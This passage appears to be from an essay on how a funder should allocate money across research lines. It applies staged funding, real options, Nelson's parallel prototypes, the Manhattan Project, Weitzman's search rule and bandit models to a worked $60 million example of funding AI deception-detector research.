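Good researchers may not leave a secure job for six months of pilot funding. Suppose that, one time in ten, the winning team can't complete its line of research because the people it needed went elsewhere. The chance of success under staged funding then drops from 0.544 to 0.489, and the break-even deadline risk drops from 26% to 18%. If the lines need similar skills, the funder can reduce this loss by promising people longer contracts and moving them to whichever line goes ahead. This commits some of the money to staff but lets the funder choose the approach later.

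Late orders can make the main stage more expensive. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models the choice between upfront and staged funding for companies backed by venture capital. In the model, raising more of the money at the start lowers the cost of the project, but it gives up the benefit of being able to decide later and worsens agency problems, which arise when the people spending the money have different interests from those providing it. Staging reduces these problems because a team that has to come back for more money has a reason to use the first payment well.

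If late orders raised the cost of the main stage by 10%, to $49.5 million, the funder couldn't run three pilots and still finish a line. Dropping C's pilot would reduce the amount committed now from $15 million to $10 million and raise the amount held back from $45 million to $50 million, just enough for the main stage. The chance of success would fall to about 0.50. Late equipment can also add months, which count toward $d$.

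The staged plan also leaves no money for overruns, while the fixed plan leaves $10 million, enough to cover a 22% overrun on A's main stage.

The reserve may also disappear before anyone uses it. A new director may want the money for something else, or a government making cuts may start with unspent funds. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, modeled investors who expect funding to be scarce later. Giving a new company more money at the start protects it from a later shortage, but makes the option to stop funding it less valuable. In their model, the risk of a shortage affects innovative companies most, for which the option to stop is most valuable.

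In the example, a 15% chance of losing the reserve reduces the staged plan's chance of success to 0.46. Losing a tenth of the money is as bad as losing all of it, because the remaining $40.5 million isn't enough to finish any line of research. The funder can largely avoid this risk by securing the whole sum for detection research on the first day and deciding later which line gets it. A restricted fund secures the money better than an unspent item in next year's budget.

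Losses that look modest one at a time can together outweigh the option value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the result comes too late, a 10% chance that the team can't hold together and a 10% chance that the reserve disappears. If the three are independent, the staged plan succeeds with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.544 \approx 0.396,$$

slightly worse than completing A straight away.

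### The theory of funding in stages

Economists call the ability to continue, change or abandon a project later a *real option*. The term is an analogy with financial options, which give their owners the right but not the obligation to buy or sell something later.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) made an early case for keeping options open in research. He pointed out that a funder's preferences among lines of research are usually weak at first and become sharper as results come in. He recommended starting with a wide variety of studies, gradually dropping the less promising ones, and basing each step on everything learned so far. That requires teams to share their results, which competing teams may not want to do.

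Choosing late also requires a first stage that the funder can afford to run several times. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of RAND described how the US military had moved away from choosing late. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps flew them before picking a winner. By around 1960 the Air Force usually chose from drawings and the companies' own estimates, and it tended to favour the optimistic ones. The official reason was that developing a new aircraft or missile now cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. Hitch didn't think the new policy worked well, but he conceded that even the government might not be able to pay for several developments at once. The funder in the example would have the same difficulty if a pilot cost $10 million of each line's $50 million, because it could run only two pilots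 and still have enough money to finish one line.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when a funder should pay for the next stage of a single project. Each stage in their model costs money and reveals something about the final benefit. The funder gets that benefit only by finishing the project, but can stop at any time.

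Let $C$ be the expected cost of finishing, $\mu$ the current estimate of the benefit, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation around that estimate, which measures how far off it is likely to be. A funder who had to decide once and for all would go ahead if $\mu$ was larger than $C$. A funder who can stop later should continue if

$$C \le E[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,], \qquad Y \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

To apply this, the funder takes a bell curve centred on zero (not on $\mu$) with standard deviation $\sigma$, discards everything below $\mu$, and averages what remains. The funder continues if the average is at least $C$.

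With $45 million left to spend and no uncertainty, the estimated benefit has to reach $45 million, as under the ordinary rule. That threshold falls to about $35 million if the standard deviation is $22.5 million, and to about $14 million if it is $45 million. Once the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, or $56 million here, the funder should pay for the next stage even if the estimated benefit is slightly negative.

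It can make sense for a funder to start a project that it expects to cost more than it is worth, because it can stop if the results stay poor and finish if they turn out much better than expected. Roberts and Weitzman compare this to an oil company that pays for a cheap seismic test on a field it expects to lose money on, because the test might show that the field is worth drilling.

The exact formula holds only if doubt about the benefit shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman chose this condition partly as a compromise between Klein, who thought the doubt shrinks faster, and Scherer, who thought it often shrinks more slowly. They also worked out the general shape of the rule for both alternatives. If early work removes a lot of doubt cheaply, as wind-tunnel tests on small models do, the funder should be lenient at the start and stricter near the end. The funder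 should be strict at the start if most of the learning comes late. A deception detector could fit either case, depending on whether the main doubt is about feasibility or reliability.

A team that can choose which stage to do first should start with the one that removes the most uncertainty per dollar. The funder may learn more from one test of a detector on a model trained to evade it than from ten tests the detector is almost sure to pass.

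The formula can't set the size of the reserve in the example. It considers only one project, but completing A would use up the money that B needs, so A must be a better use of the money than competing projects as well as worth its own cost. The formula also assumes that learning happens in small steps, whereas the pilot moves A from 0.40 to either 0.73 or 0.14 in one step. Still, a wide range of possible benefits and a cheap way to narrow it are both reasons to start a project without promising to finish it.

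### What one bad result should change

A reserve is useful only if the funder responds sensibly to results, and one bad result doesn't always justify stopping. In *Should We Give Up After Solyndra?*, Webster, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues (2015) studied whether to stop after a failure in energy research. Solyndra was an American solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving $539 million in government-backed loans, and critics used its failure to argue against more spending on solar.

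Webster and colleagues built a model of the economy and climate in which a planner divides research money between two carbon-free technologies over seven stages. Research lowers each technology's cost by an uncertain amount. In their main case study, the technologies were wind and solar, and solar started out 67% more expensive than wind. They used patent citations to estimate how much research results vary, and gave solar the more lopsided distribution, with many poor results and a few very good ones.

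If research results were certain, the best plan would give solar about a fifth as much research money as wind. When results are uncertain, the best plan gives solar nearly half as much as wind in the first stage, or about a third of the total. Solar research becomes more valuable as the range of possible results widens, because a very good result could make solar cheaper than wind, while a poor one would leave its cost roughly unchanged.

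In 387 of 1,000 simulations, solar research was less than half as productive as average in the first stage. The best second-stage budget for solar in those cases was $634 million, only 11% below the overall figure of $710 million. After three poor stages in a row, the best budget was effectively zero.

This patience doesn't apply to the $60 million example, where a single negative pilot cuts A's chance of working from 0.40 to 0.14. The pilot tests whether A works, and that won't change. In the energy model, the luck in each stage is independent of the luck in the one before, so a poor first stage leaves solar behind but doesn't help predict how productive the next round of research will be.

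A safety funder therefore has to ask why a pilot failed. If the team lost its lead engineer or its training run crashed, another attempt may go much better, and the energy result is a fair guide. If the detector missed deception it should have caught, the failure is evidence against the approach itself, and the funder should usually move the money to another approach.

The energy model also covers a much longer period. Deciding every ten years over the same period would take 35 stages, so each of the model's seven stages lasts about fifty years. Waiting for a third poor result is much easier to justify over that period than when a detector may be needed within a few years.

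Webster and colleagues compared planning under uncertainty with planning under certainty. Their figures support giving some early money to a research line that is behind but could improve a great deal. The figures don't measure how much a reserve adds, because the study didn't compare an adaptive plan with a fixed one.

### The 70-20-10 rule

A fixed ratio is much easier to apply than any of these calculations, and the best-known one for innovation comes from Google. In the *2004 Founders' Letter*, Sergey Brin wrote that 70% of the company's effort went to search and advertising, 20% to adjacent products such as Gmail, and 10% to anything else. He argued that extra resources bring diminishing returns, so a company shouldn't put everything into its main product. His argument supports spreading resources, but it doesn't explain why the split should be 70, 20 and 10.

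eWeek's *Google Reveals Its Product Formula* reports that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told analysts that the rule came from Brin's mathematical calculations. The letter doesn't include any. When Battelle (2005), in *My golden rule*, interviewed Schmidt, he described the rule as a way for managers to divide their time. For a while Google had even put the three kinds of project in different rooms, so that executives would notice if they spent too long in one.

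The categories weren't precise either. Google's *2007 Founders' Letter* reports that the company still followed the rule but was debating which category Gmail and Docs belonged in.

*Managing Your Innovation Portfolio* (Nagji and Tuff, 2012), by two consultants at Monitor Group, provides the main evidence offered for the rule. It looked at companies in the industrial, technology and consumer goods sectors. Companies that put about 70% of their innovation activity into core products, 20% into adjacent ones and 10% into "transformational" ones typically had share prices 10% to 20% higher relative to earnings than their peers.

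Nagji and Tuff report no sample size with this result, and a correlation can't show that the split raised the share price. Investors may value a company highly for other reasons, and a successful company may find it easier to afford a few long shots. They also say the ratio is an average, not a magic formula, and describe a consumer goods company with a sensible split of 80-18-2 and a technology company with one of 45-40-15.

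They also found that returns were roughly the reverse of spending, with transformational projects producing 70% of the long-term gains from innovation and core projects 10%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a dollar spent on transformational work earned 49 times as much as a dollar spent on the core. But the next long shot may be much worse than the ones companies already fund, so this doesn't mean they should move all their money. The figures also come from high-performing companies, so they may leave out many whose long shots failed.

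The rule wouldn't tell a funder how much to hold back, even if it worked well for companies, because it sorts projects by how far they are from the existing business. A company could follow it and commit its whole budget on the first day, including the 10% for new ideas, leaving no reserve. Borrowing the rule's numbers wouldn't help in the example either. A 10% reserve would be $6 million, enough for one pilot, and a 30% reserve would be $18 million, far too little to finish a line. The staged plan needs to hold back 75% because the main stage costs $45 million of the $60 million.

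### Setting a reserve

The calculation for a real budget follows the same steps.

1. **Price the main stages.** Estimate what each line would need after its pilot, including an allowance for overruns. A reserve smaller than this can't finish the line, so the funder has to raise more money, drop a pilot or find a smaller version of the work.

2. **Work out the best fixed plan.** This is the figure to beat, and it should use the same estimates as the staged plan. In the example it is 0.40.

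3. **Write down what each set of pilot results would change.** If the same line wins in every case, commit to it now and don't pay for pilots of the others. Otherwise, add up the chances of success across the cases.

4. **Subtract the costs of waiting.** Multiply the staged plan's chance of success by the chances that the result arrives in time, that the team stays together and that the money is still there. If two of these tend to go wrong together, estimate them jointly.

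5. **Fix the most expensive problem before choosing.** If the staged plan loses narrowly, a quicker decision or a protected fund may be enough to put it ahead. If it still loses, commit the money to the best line.

6. **Repeat the calculation with worse pilots.** At a six-month delay and a 3% monthly chance of missing the deadline, the staged plan wins with the original error rates, 0.45 to 0.40. If failing lines pass their pilots half the time, it loses, 0.38 to 0.40. A funder who can't rule out the worse error rate should look for a harder test before relying on the pilots.

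7. **Decide what happens if every pilot fails.** In the example this happens 24% of the time, and the best remaining line has a 14% chance of working. Spending the $45 million on it makes sense only if a detector is worth more than about $315 million. Otherwise the funder should release the money, ideally by a date set in advance, so that it doesn't sit unused while other research goes without.

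## How many approaches to fund at once

The staged plan pilots three research lines but completes only one, and waiting for the pilots can mean missing the deadline. A funder with more money could avoid the wait by taking several lines further at once. The number worth funding depends on each line's cost, its chance of success, and how much the lines have in common.

### Nelson's fighter prototypes

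Richard Nelson, whose survey of industrial laboratories appears above, studied this question for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) modelled a developer who runs several projects through their cheap early stages and then chooses among them. He published a version with a numerical example in 1961. Scherer (2011), who had argued with Klein about fighter planes, reworks and criticises that example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

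In the example, the Air Force can build a prototype of any of several designs for $10 million in 20 months. With probability 0.4, tests show that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has found one, and otherwise finishes a poor one.

All $n$ prototypes turn out poor with probability $0.6^n$, so the expected cost in millions of dollars is $10n + 50 + 50 \times 0.6^n$ and the expected time in months is $40 + 30 \times 0.6^n$.

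| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Funding two prototypes is faster and cheaper on average than funding one. The second costs $10 million, but there is a 24% chance that the first will be poor and the second good. That outcome saves $50 million, so the second prototype saves $12 million on average. A third saves only $7.2 million on average, so it is worth funding only if finishing sooner also has value. At Nelson's figure of $1 million for each month saved, funding three prototypes is best.

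The early tests are useful because they show, before most of the money is spent, which design will be cheap to finish. If a prototype cost more than $12 million, the second would cost more money than it saved, leaving aside the value of finishing sooner. Nelson thought parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile in cases like this, where the developer wants a large technical advance, doesn't know which approach is best, and can build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

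Nelson advised cutting projects as the estimates improve. In the example, the Air Force can drop everything else once it has one good design, because a second would be no better. If all the prototypes are poor, it could try another design, which would take $10 million and 20 months and have a 0.4 chance of saving $50 million and 30 months. If each month is valued at $1 million, the attempt would cost $30 million and save $32 million on average, so it is only just worthwhile. More generally, a trailing project is worth keeping if its chance of overtaking the leader, multiplied by the gain if it does, exceeds the cost of its next stage.

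The argument for funding several approaches at once rests largely on time pressure. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Nelson as recommending parallel work when nobody knows enough to choose confidently and there is too little time to try the alternatives one at a time. A developer with plenty of time should do more background research first.

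### What each further line adds

In Nelson's example, the Air Force always gets a plane, even if all its prototypes are poor. A safety funder may get nothing, so it also needs to know the chance that at least one line of research works.

Suppose there are $n$ lines, each of which works with probability $p$ independently of the others. One line fails with probability $1-p$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

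$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$, the first line adds 0.30 to the chance of success, the second 0.21, the third 0.147 and the fourth 0.103. Each adds 70% as much as the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the earlier lines fail. If success is worth $V$ and each line costs $c$, the $n$th line is worth funding when

$$V\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} > c.$$

Scherer applied the same reasoning to large numbers of cheap experiments, like the early search for drug molecules. In one of his cases, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of working, and a success brings in $25,000 a year from year 2 to year 25. Discounted at 6% a year, those benefits are worth about $296,000 at the start. The formula gives 108 experiments, the same number Scherer found for a developer who runs them all in the first year. Together, they have a 66% chance of producing at least one success.

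The best number of approaches rises with the benefit of success. Scherer also concluded that a lower chance of success calls for more approaches, but this is true only up to a point. With the same costs and benefits, the formula gives 53 experiments if each has a 5% chance of working and 108 if each has a 1% chance. At 0.5% the number falls to 79, and below about 0.34% even the first experiment isn't worth its cost. A low chance of success is therefore not enough reason to fund many approaches.

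Scherer simulated how the cost per trial affects the best number of trials when projects differ in value. He drew 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous, and simulated throwing darts at them at random. He repeated this with 40 sets of payoffs. The best number of throws was at least 100, the most he tried, when each throw cost $4,000 or less. It was 50 at $6,000 a throw and 20 at $8,000. The exact numbers aren't reliable because a few huge payoffs made the results vary widely, but the best number clearly fell as throws became more expensive. The simulation fits a search for several useful inventions better than a search for one deception detector, because each new payoff he hit had its own value.

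### Running lines in batches

Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once, but Scherer pointed out that the Air Force could also build them one at a time. It would finish the first good design it found, and settle for a poor one only if three prototypes in a row were poor. This costs $80.4 million and takes 65.7 months on average. Compared with building three prototypes at once, it saves about $10 million but takes 19 months longer, so it's better only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.54 million.

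Scherer's later calculations support combining parallel and sequential experiments. When each experiment had a 1% chance of success, running them in two yearly batches was much more profitable than running them all at once, since an early success made the second batch unnecessary. Using three or four batches instead of two added little profit. The expected time rose from 1 year with one batch to 1.42 years with two and 1.92 years with four.

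The first batch of projects should usually be the smallest. In an example from Scherer's work in the 1960s, each project had a 5% chance of success and the developer wanted a 95% chance overall. The cheapest schedule was to start 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects over six successive periods. If some projects are more likely to succeed than others, the most promising should go first.

These calculations assume that the developer learns nothing from a failure about what to try next. If the developer does learn something, the case for trying approaches in sequence is stronger. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* makes this point about product design, where parallel tests finish sooner but the developer runs more of them because they can't build on earlier results. Teams working at the same time can also learn from each other, which favours parallel work if the funder gets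 them to share results.

Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, used actual projects and a computer simulation to study whether managers should fund several approaches at once. They found that this parallel strategy can give a manager better information, keep options open, and hedge against one approach turning out badly. They also found that managers could collect the economic data needed for the choice, and that ignoring it was likely to be costly. For a safety funder, this means asking each team what its next stage will cost and when its results will show how its approach compares with the others.

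Results may take longer to show which approach is best than Klein's work suggests. In *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, Abernathy (1971) inferred the rate of learning from the choices and outcomes in 21 research and development projects, and found that a fairly slow rate explained them best. This evidence is indirect, but it gives funders reason to be wary of assuming that a pilot costing a tenth of the total will identify the best approach.

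### The example with a larger budget

The funder in the $60 million example would need $150 million to complete A, B and C at once. If it can tell which finished detector works, it succeeds with probability 0.664. The staged plan costs $60 million. With perfect pilots and a 25% deadline risk, its chance of success is

$$0.75 \times 0.664 = 0.498.$$

The extra $90 million therefore raises the probability of success by 0.166. This is worth the money only if $0.166V > 90$, which means a working detector must be worth more than about $542 million.

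The funder could also complete only A and B, or start the main stages of all three lines immediately, while the pilots are running, and stop two of them when the results arrive. At the earlier monthly risk of 3%, a 25% deadline risk corresponds to a delay of about nine months. If the main stage takes three years and spending is even, nine months of it costs a quarter of the $45 million. Starting all three lines early would then cost $82.5 million: $15 million for the three pilots, $33.75 million for nine months of main-stage work on all three lines, and $33.75 million to finish one line.

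| Plan | Cost ($ million) | Success with perfect pilots | Success with the original error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete A | 50 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Pilot all three, then complete one | 60 | 0.498 | 0.408 |
| Start all three, stop two after the pilots | 82.5 | 0.664 | 0.544 |
| Complete A and B | 100 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Complete all three | 150 | 0.664 | 0.664 |

If nobody can stop a main stage partway, completing A and B is better at $542 million than either of the plans that gave that threshold. With perfect pilots, the staged plan is best up to about $488 million, and completing A and B is best between about $488 million and $595 million. Completing all three is best only above about $595 million, because line C costs $50 million and adds just 0.084.

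If the funder can stop work partway and the pilots are perfect, starting all three and stopping two gives the same chance of success as completing all three, for little more than half the money. This plan beats the staged plan once a detector is worth more than about $136 million. Its advantage shrinks if the funder learns slowly. For example, the plan would cost $105 million if the funder needed half the main stage to see which line was best.

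With the original error rates, the staged plan is only slightly better than completing A, because the 25% deadline risk cancels nearly all the value of the pilots. All these comparisons depend heavily on how much a working detector is worth, which is discussed in "How asymmetric stakes change the allocation".

Completing more lines also makes the funder more likely to accept a detector that doesn't work. The expected number of failing detectors that reach the final test is 0.6 if the funder completes only A and 2.1 if it completes all three. If the test wrongly passes one failing detector in ten, the expected number of false passes rises from 0.06 to 0.21. The budget for parallel funding should therefore include money for a better final test.

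### Lines that share an assumption

The calculations so far treat A, B and C as independent. Suppose instead that all three look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and there is a 50% chance that deception leaves signs anyone can recognise. If it does, the lines work with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If it doesn't, none of them works. Each line's overall chance is still 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2, so a reviewer who looked at the proposals one by one would see no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now

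$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6) = 0.476.$$

| Step | Gain if the lines are independent | Gain if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Add B | 0.180 | 0.060 |
| Add C | 0.084 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.664 | 0.476 |

Together, B and C now add only 0.076 to the chance of success and cost $100 million, so funding them is worthwhile only if a detector is worth more than about $1.3 billion. Funding more lines of research like these, however many, could not raise the chance of success above 0.5.

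A fourth line with a 0.2 chance of working, if it didn't depend on the shared assumption, would add 0.12 to the chance that at least one line works when funded alongside A. That's twice what B adds, although B is more promising on its own. The funder could also test the assumption before paying for several lines that rely on it, since one test would inform the decision about all three.

In other cases, one line's failure makes the others more likely to work. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) notes that a problem in basic research may have only one right approach, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. If at most one of A, B and C could work, funding all three would succeed with probability $0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9$.

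Competing research teams tend to choose projects that are too similar. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two teams choose projects and the winner takes the whole reward. If one team moves to a less similar project, its rival becomes more likely to succeed when that team fails. Society benefits from this but the team that moved doesn't, so both teams choose projects that are more alike than is best for society. This is a theoretical result about a simple contest, and it doesn't measure how similar real projects are. It still gives a funder a reason to check for shared assumptions across applications, rather than only picking the best ones one at a time.

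### The Manhattan Project

Nelson's best-known example of parallel work was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which had to be made in a new kind of reactor. In May 1942, reviewers found no front runner among three separation methods and the reactor, and recommended pursuing all four, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, had warned that dropping a method might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

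Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that a scientific committee briefly considered backing only electromagnetic separation. It also reports that in November 1942 the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge, one of the separation methods, and took the other three routes to full scale without pilot plants. They kept several routes partly because they had given up the chance to test each one cheaply.

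By the spring of 1944, neither of the two remaining separation methods was producing uranium enriched enough for a bomb. For plutonium, the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, had concentrated on a gun that would fire one piece of the metal into another. In April it received the first reactor-made plutonium, whose atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. At that rate, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July, further measurements had confirmed that a plutonium gun would not work.

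According to Lenfle, a small group at Los Alamos had been working on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around it. He also wound down work on the plutonium gun so that the laboratory could resume it within a month if the measurements turned out to be wrong. The implosion design worked in its first test in July 1945, and the gun design worked with uranium.

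The Manhattan Project's leaders solved the uranium problem by combining methods. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion, a process they had rejected earlier, to enrich uranium slightly before it went into the other plants. By April 1945, thermal diffusion was feeding gaseous diffusion, which in turn fed electromagnetic separation. The formula $1-(1-p)^n$, which gives the chance that at least one of $n$ approaches succeeds, leaves out such combinations because it treats each approach as a separate success or failure. Two deception detectors that are each too weak to rely on might also be useful together if they catch different kinds of deception.

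When President Roosevelt approved the plan for the Manhattan Project in December 1942, its estimated cost was $400 million according to Y-12, the site of the electromagnetic plant, or $500 million according to OSTI. The project ended up costing more than $2 billion, with more than $400 million spent on building the electromagnetic plant alone. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the total at roughly $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money. A funder that copies the strategy should expect several approaches to go over budget at once.

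The history shows how a backup can save a project, but not how often parallel funding works. Suppose programmes like this one succeed 80% of the time if parallel funding is a good strategy and 50% of the time if it isn't. A single success would then multiply the odds that it's a good strategy by only 1.6. Even that overstates the evidence, because Nelson picked the example knowing it had succeeded. The programme also had almost unlimited money and the support of much of American industry, so the parallel routes may not fully explain its success. Ord (2022) sees a similar limit in using the bomb's development as a guide to AI, because chance plays a large part in developing a world-changing technology, and even a repeat in the same conditions might turn out differently.

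### Duplicated effort and scarce researchers

One objection to parallel funding is that it pays several teams to do the same job. In *Parallel Experimentation*, Ellerman imagines a critic asking why an organisation wouldn't just put its resources into the best option. Ellerman suspects that large organisations like this argument partly because spreading the money would make them look as if they didn't know what they were doing.

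Nelson rightly argued that parallel projects aren't duplicates if they use different designs, but much of the extra work may still be wasted if those designs share an assumption. Some work, such as building the deceptive test models, is the same for every approach, and the funder should pay for it only once.

Ellerman points out that running several lines at once also makes their results easier to interpret. If A catches 90% of the planted deception in its pilot, and B and C catch 90% of it on the same models, the test may simply be easy. A funder that had paid only for A might not have noticed this.

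The worry about scarce researchers is more serious, because extra money may not produce extra researchers. Suppose 30 researchers can finish any one of three research lines, A, B and C, in a year, and a line takes three times as long with a third of the staff. If all 30 work on one line at a time, they finish A after one year, B after two and C after three. If they split into three teams of ten, all three lines take three years, which delays A and B without finishing C any sooner.

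Splitting the group makes more sense if a line can't use 30 people well. If ten researchers could finish A in 15 months because much of the work is waiting for training runs, and B and C are similar, three teams of ten would finish all three lines in that time. The funder should ask each team how much sooner it would finish with twice the staff. If the answer is "not much", the additional researchers would do more good on another line.

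Small teams may also never finish. Black discusses product development groups that take on far more projects than they can staff. In the example, suppose a fully staffed team always finishes its line but an understaffed team has a 52% chance of finishing. Funding all three lines would then succeed about 40% of the time, no better than fully staffing A alone, and would cost up to three times as much. A funder in this position should fund only as many lines as it can fully staff.

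## Rules for moving money as results arrive

A funder who can staff only one research line at a time has to decide which to try first and, after each result, whether to try another. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a version of this problem in which the funder pays to find out what each line yields, can stop at any time, and uses only the best result.

### Weitzman's search rule

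Weitzman's solution gives each line a single number, its *reservation value*. Take a line that costs $c$ and yields $R$ with probability $p$, and otherwise yields nothing. Suppose the funder already has a result worth $z$. Trying the line costs $c$ and has a probability $p$ of improving the result by $R - z$, so it is worth trying if $p(R - z) > c$. The reservation value is the $z$ at which the two sides are equal:

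$$z = R - \frac{c}{p}.$$

The funder tries research lines in descending order of reservation value. It stops when the best result so far is worth more than the reservation value of every untried line.

This rule can put a long shot ahead of a safer line with a higher expected return. Suppose each costs 5, and the long shot has a 0.1 chance of yielding 300 while the safe line has a 0.9 chance of yielding 100. On its own, the long shot has an expected net return of 25, and the safe line has one of 85. But their reservation values are 250 and 94.4, so the long shot goes first.

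If the long shot yields 300, the funder stops. Otherwise it tries the safe line. The expected return is

$$-5 + 0.1 \times 300 + 0.9 \times 85 = 101.5.$$

A funder who starts with the safe line and gets 100 should still try the long shot, because 250 is more than 100. It therefore always pays for both lines, and expects

$$-10 + 0.1 \times 300 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 100 = 101.0.$$

Both orders end with the same results. Starting with the long shot is better only because it has a one-in-ten chance of working, in which case the funder saves the 5 it would have spent on the safe line.

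The gain is similarly small in Weitzman's own example, where a research department chooses between two production processes. One is cheaper to develop, takes half as long and has a much higher expected return, but starting with the other raises the expected payoff from 55.9 to 56.3. However, *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) reports that always choosing the line with the best immediate expected gain can do arbitrarily worse than Weitzman's rule.

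The rule doesn't favour long shots that have the same payoff as the other options. Lines A, B and C in the $60 million example all aim at the same detector, so $R$ is the same for each, and the funder should start with A, which has the highest chance of success per dollar. With $150 million and plenty of time, it could complete A, then B only if A failed, and C only if both failed. Its probability of success would be 0.664, the same as if it funded all three at once, but it would spend $101 million on average. It should go on to C only if a detector is worth more than $250 million.

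### Adding pilots and deadlines

Weitzman assumed that a funder who starts a line pays its whole cost. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a later version of his model in which the funder pays for each line in stages and can stop after any stage. The same kind of rule is still optimal, but the funder recalculates a line's reservation value after each stage.

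For a detector worth $V$ million dollars, each reservation value in the $60 million example is $V$ minus a figure in this table.

| Line | Before its pilot | After a positive pilot | After a negative pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.5 | 61.9 | 315 |
| B | 92.1 | 71.3 | 465 |
| C | 121.3 | 90.0 | 765 |

A's first figure assumes spending $5 million on its pilot and another $45 million if the pilot is positive. The pilot is positive in 44% of cases, so average spending is $24.8 million. This plan has a 32% chance of producing a working detector, so the average spending per working detector is $24.8/0.32 = 77.5$ million dollars.

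The funder always works on the line with the lowest figure, so it starts with A's pilot. If the pilot is positive, A's figure falls to 61.9 and the funder completes A without piloting B or C. If the pilot is negative, A's figure rises to 315 and the funder pilots B next.

With $60 million, running the pilots in this order leads to the same final choices as running all three at once, so the chance of success is still 0.544. The funder saves about $5.5 million on average by skipping pilots it doesn't need. But if each pilot takes six months and the monthly deadline risk is 3%, as before, running them in sequence lowers the chance of success in time to about 0.41, compared with 0.45 for running them all at once. A funder who values a detector at several hundred million dollars should therefore pay for all three at once.

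The rule can also fail to give the best choice when the funder can afford to try only some of the lines, as Weitzman pointed out. If the funder in the long-shot case could afford only one line, it should choose the safe one.

He suggested using a high discount rate as a rough substitute for a deadline. If a reward keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its value while the funder waits for a line's result, the reservation value becomes

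$$z = \frac{\beta p R - c}{1 - \beta + \beta p}.$$

Suppose each line in the long-shot case takes a year and rewards lose 3% of their value each month, so $\beta$ is about 0.69. The long shot's reservation value falls to 42 and the safe line's to 62, which reverses their order. Starting with the safe line now gives an expected 58.5, compared with 51.7 for starting with the long shot. A funder that ignored time pressure and kept the original order would therefore lose 6.8, far more than the 0.5 it gained from that order before.

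Weitzman also assumed that one line's result reveals nothing about the others. If lines share an assumption, it may be better to start with a line that tests it, even if that line isn't the most promising. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) found that a reservation-value rule remains optimal for a large class of ways of learning during the search. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when results can depend on one another in any way, even finding a good approximation to the optimal strategy can be computationally infeasible. With three or four lines, a funder can list the possible results and work backwards from them.

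### Multi-armed bandits

Weitzman's funder uses one result at the end of the search. In many other problems, each choice brings its own reward. In the standard example, a gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payout rates and must decide which to play next. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, and each option is an arm. Playing the arm that has paid best so far earns money now, while trying another may reveal a better one.

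Clinical trials have the same structure, since a doctor wants both to treat the next patient well and to learn which treatment is best. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, explain how John Gittins and a colleague solved one form of the problem in 1974. The 1974 rule calculates a *Gittins index* for each arm from that arm's record alone, then plays the arm with the highest index. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the highest price per play worth paying to continue with an arm. Weitzman's reservation value is a special case of this index.

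Suppose a treatment has worked for five of seven patients and another is untested. If the doctor initially considers every success rate equally likely, the tested treatment has an expected success rate of 67% and the untested one has 50%. But in Villar and colleagues' table, where each patient counts 1% less than the one before, the tested treatment has a Gittins index of 0.82 and the untested one has 0.87. The next patient should get the untested treatment because its index is higher. If it fails, its index drops to 0.70 and the doctor goes back to the tested treatment.

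Trying the untested treatment is worthwhile because many later patients could benefit. But with only two patients left, continuing with the tested treatment gives an expected 1.33 successes, while trying the untested one first gives 1.17.

The Gittins theorem requires an endless series of decisions, with later rewards discounted at a constant rate. It also requires that the decision-maker play one arm at a time while the others stay unchanged. Scully and Terenin note that the index solves few problems exactly, though it can still work well in some others.

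*Upper-confidence rules* need less information about the future. They add a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average result and choose the highest total. A common form is

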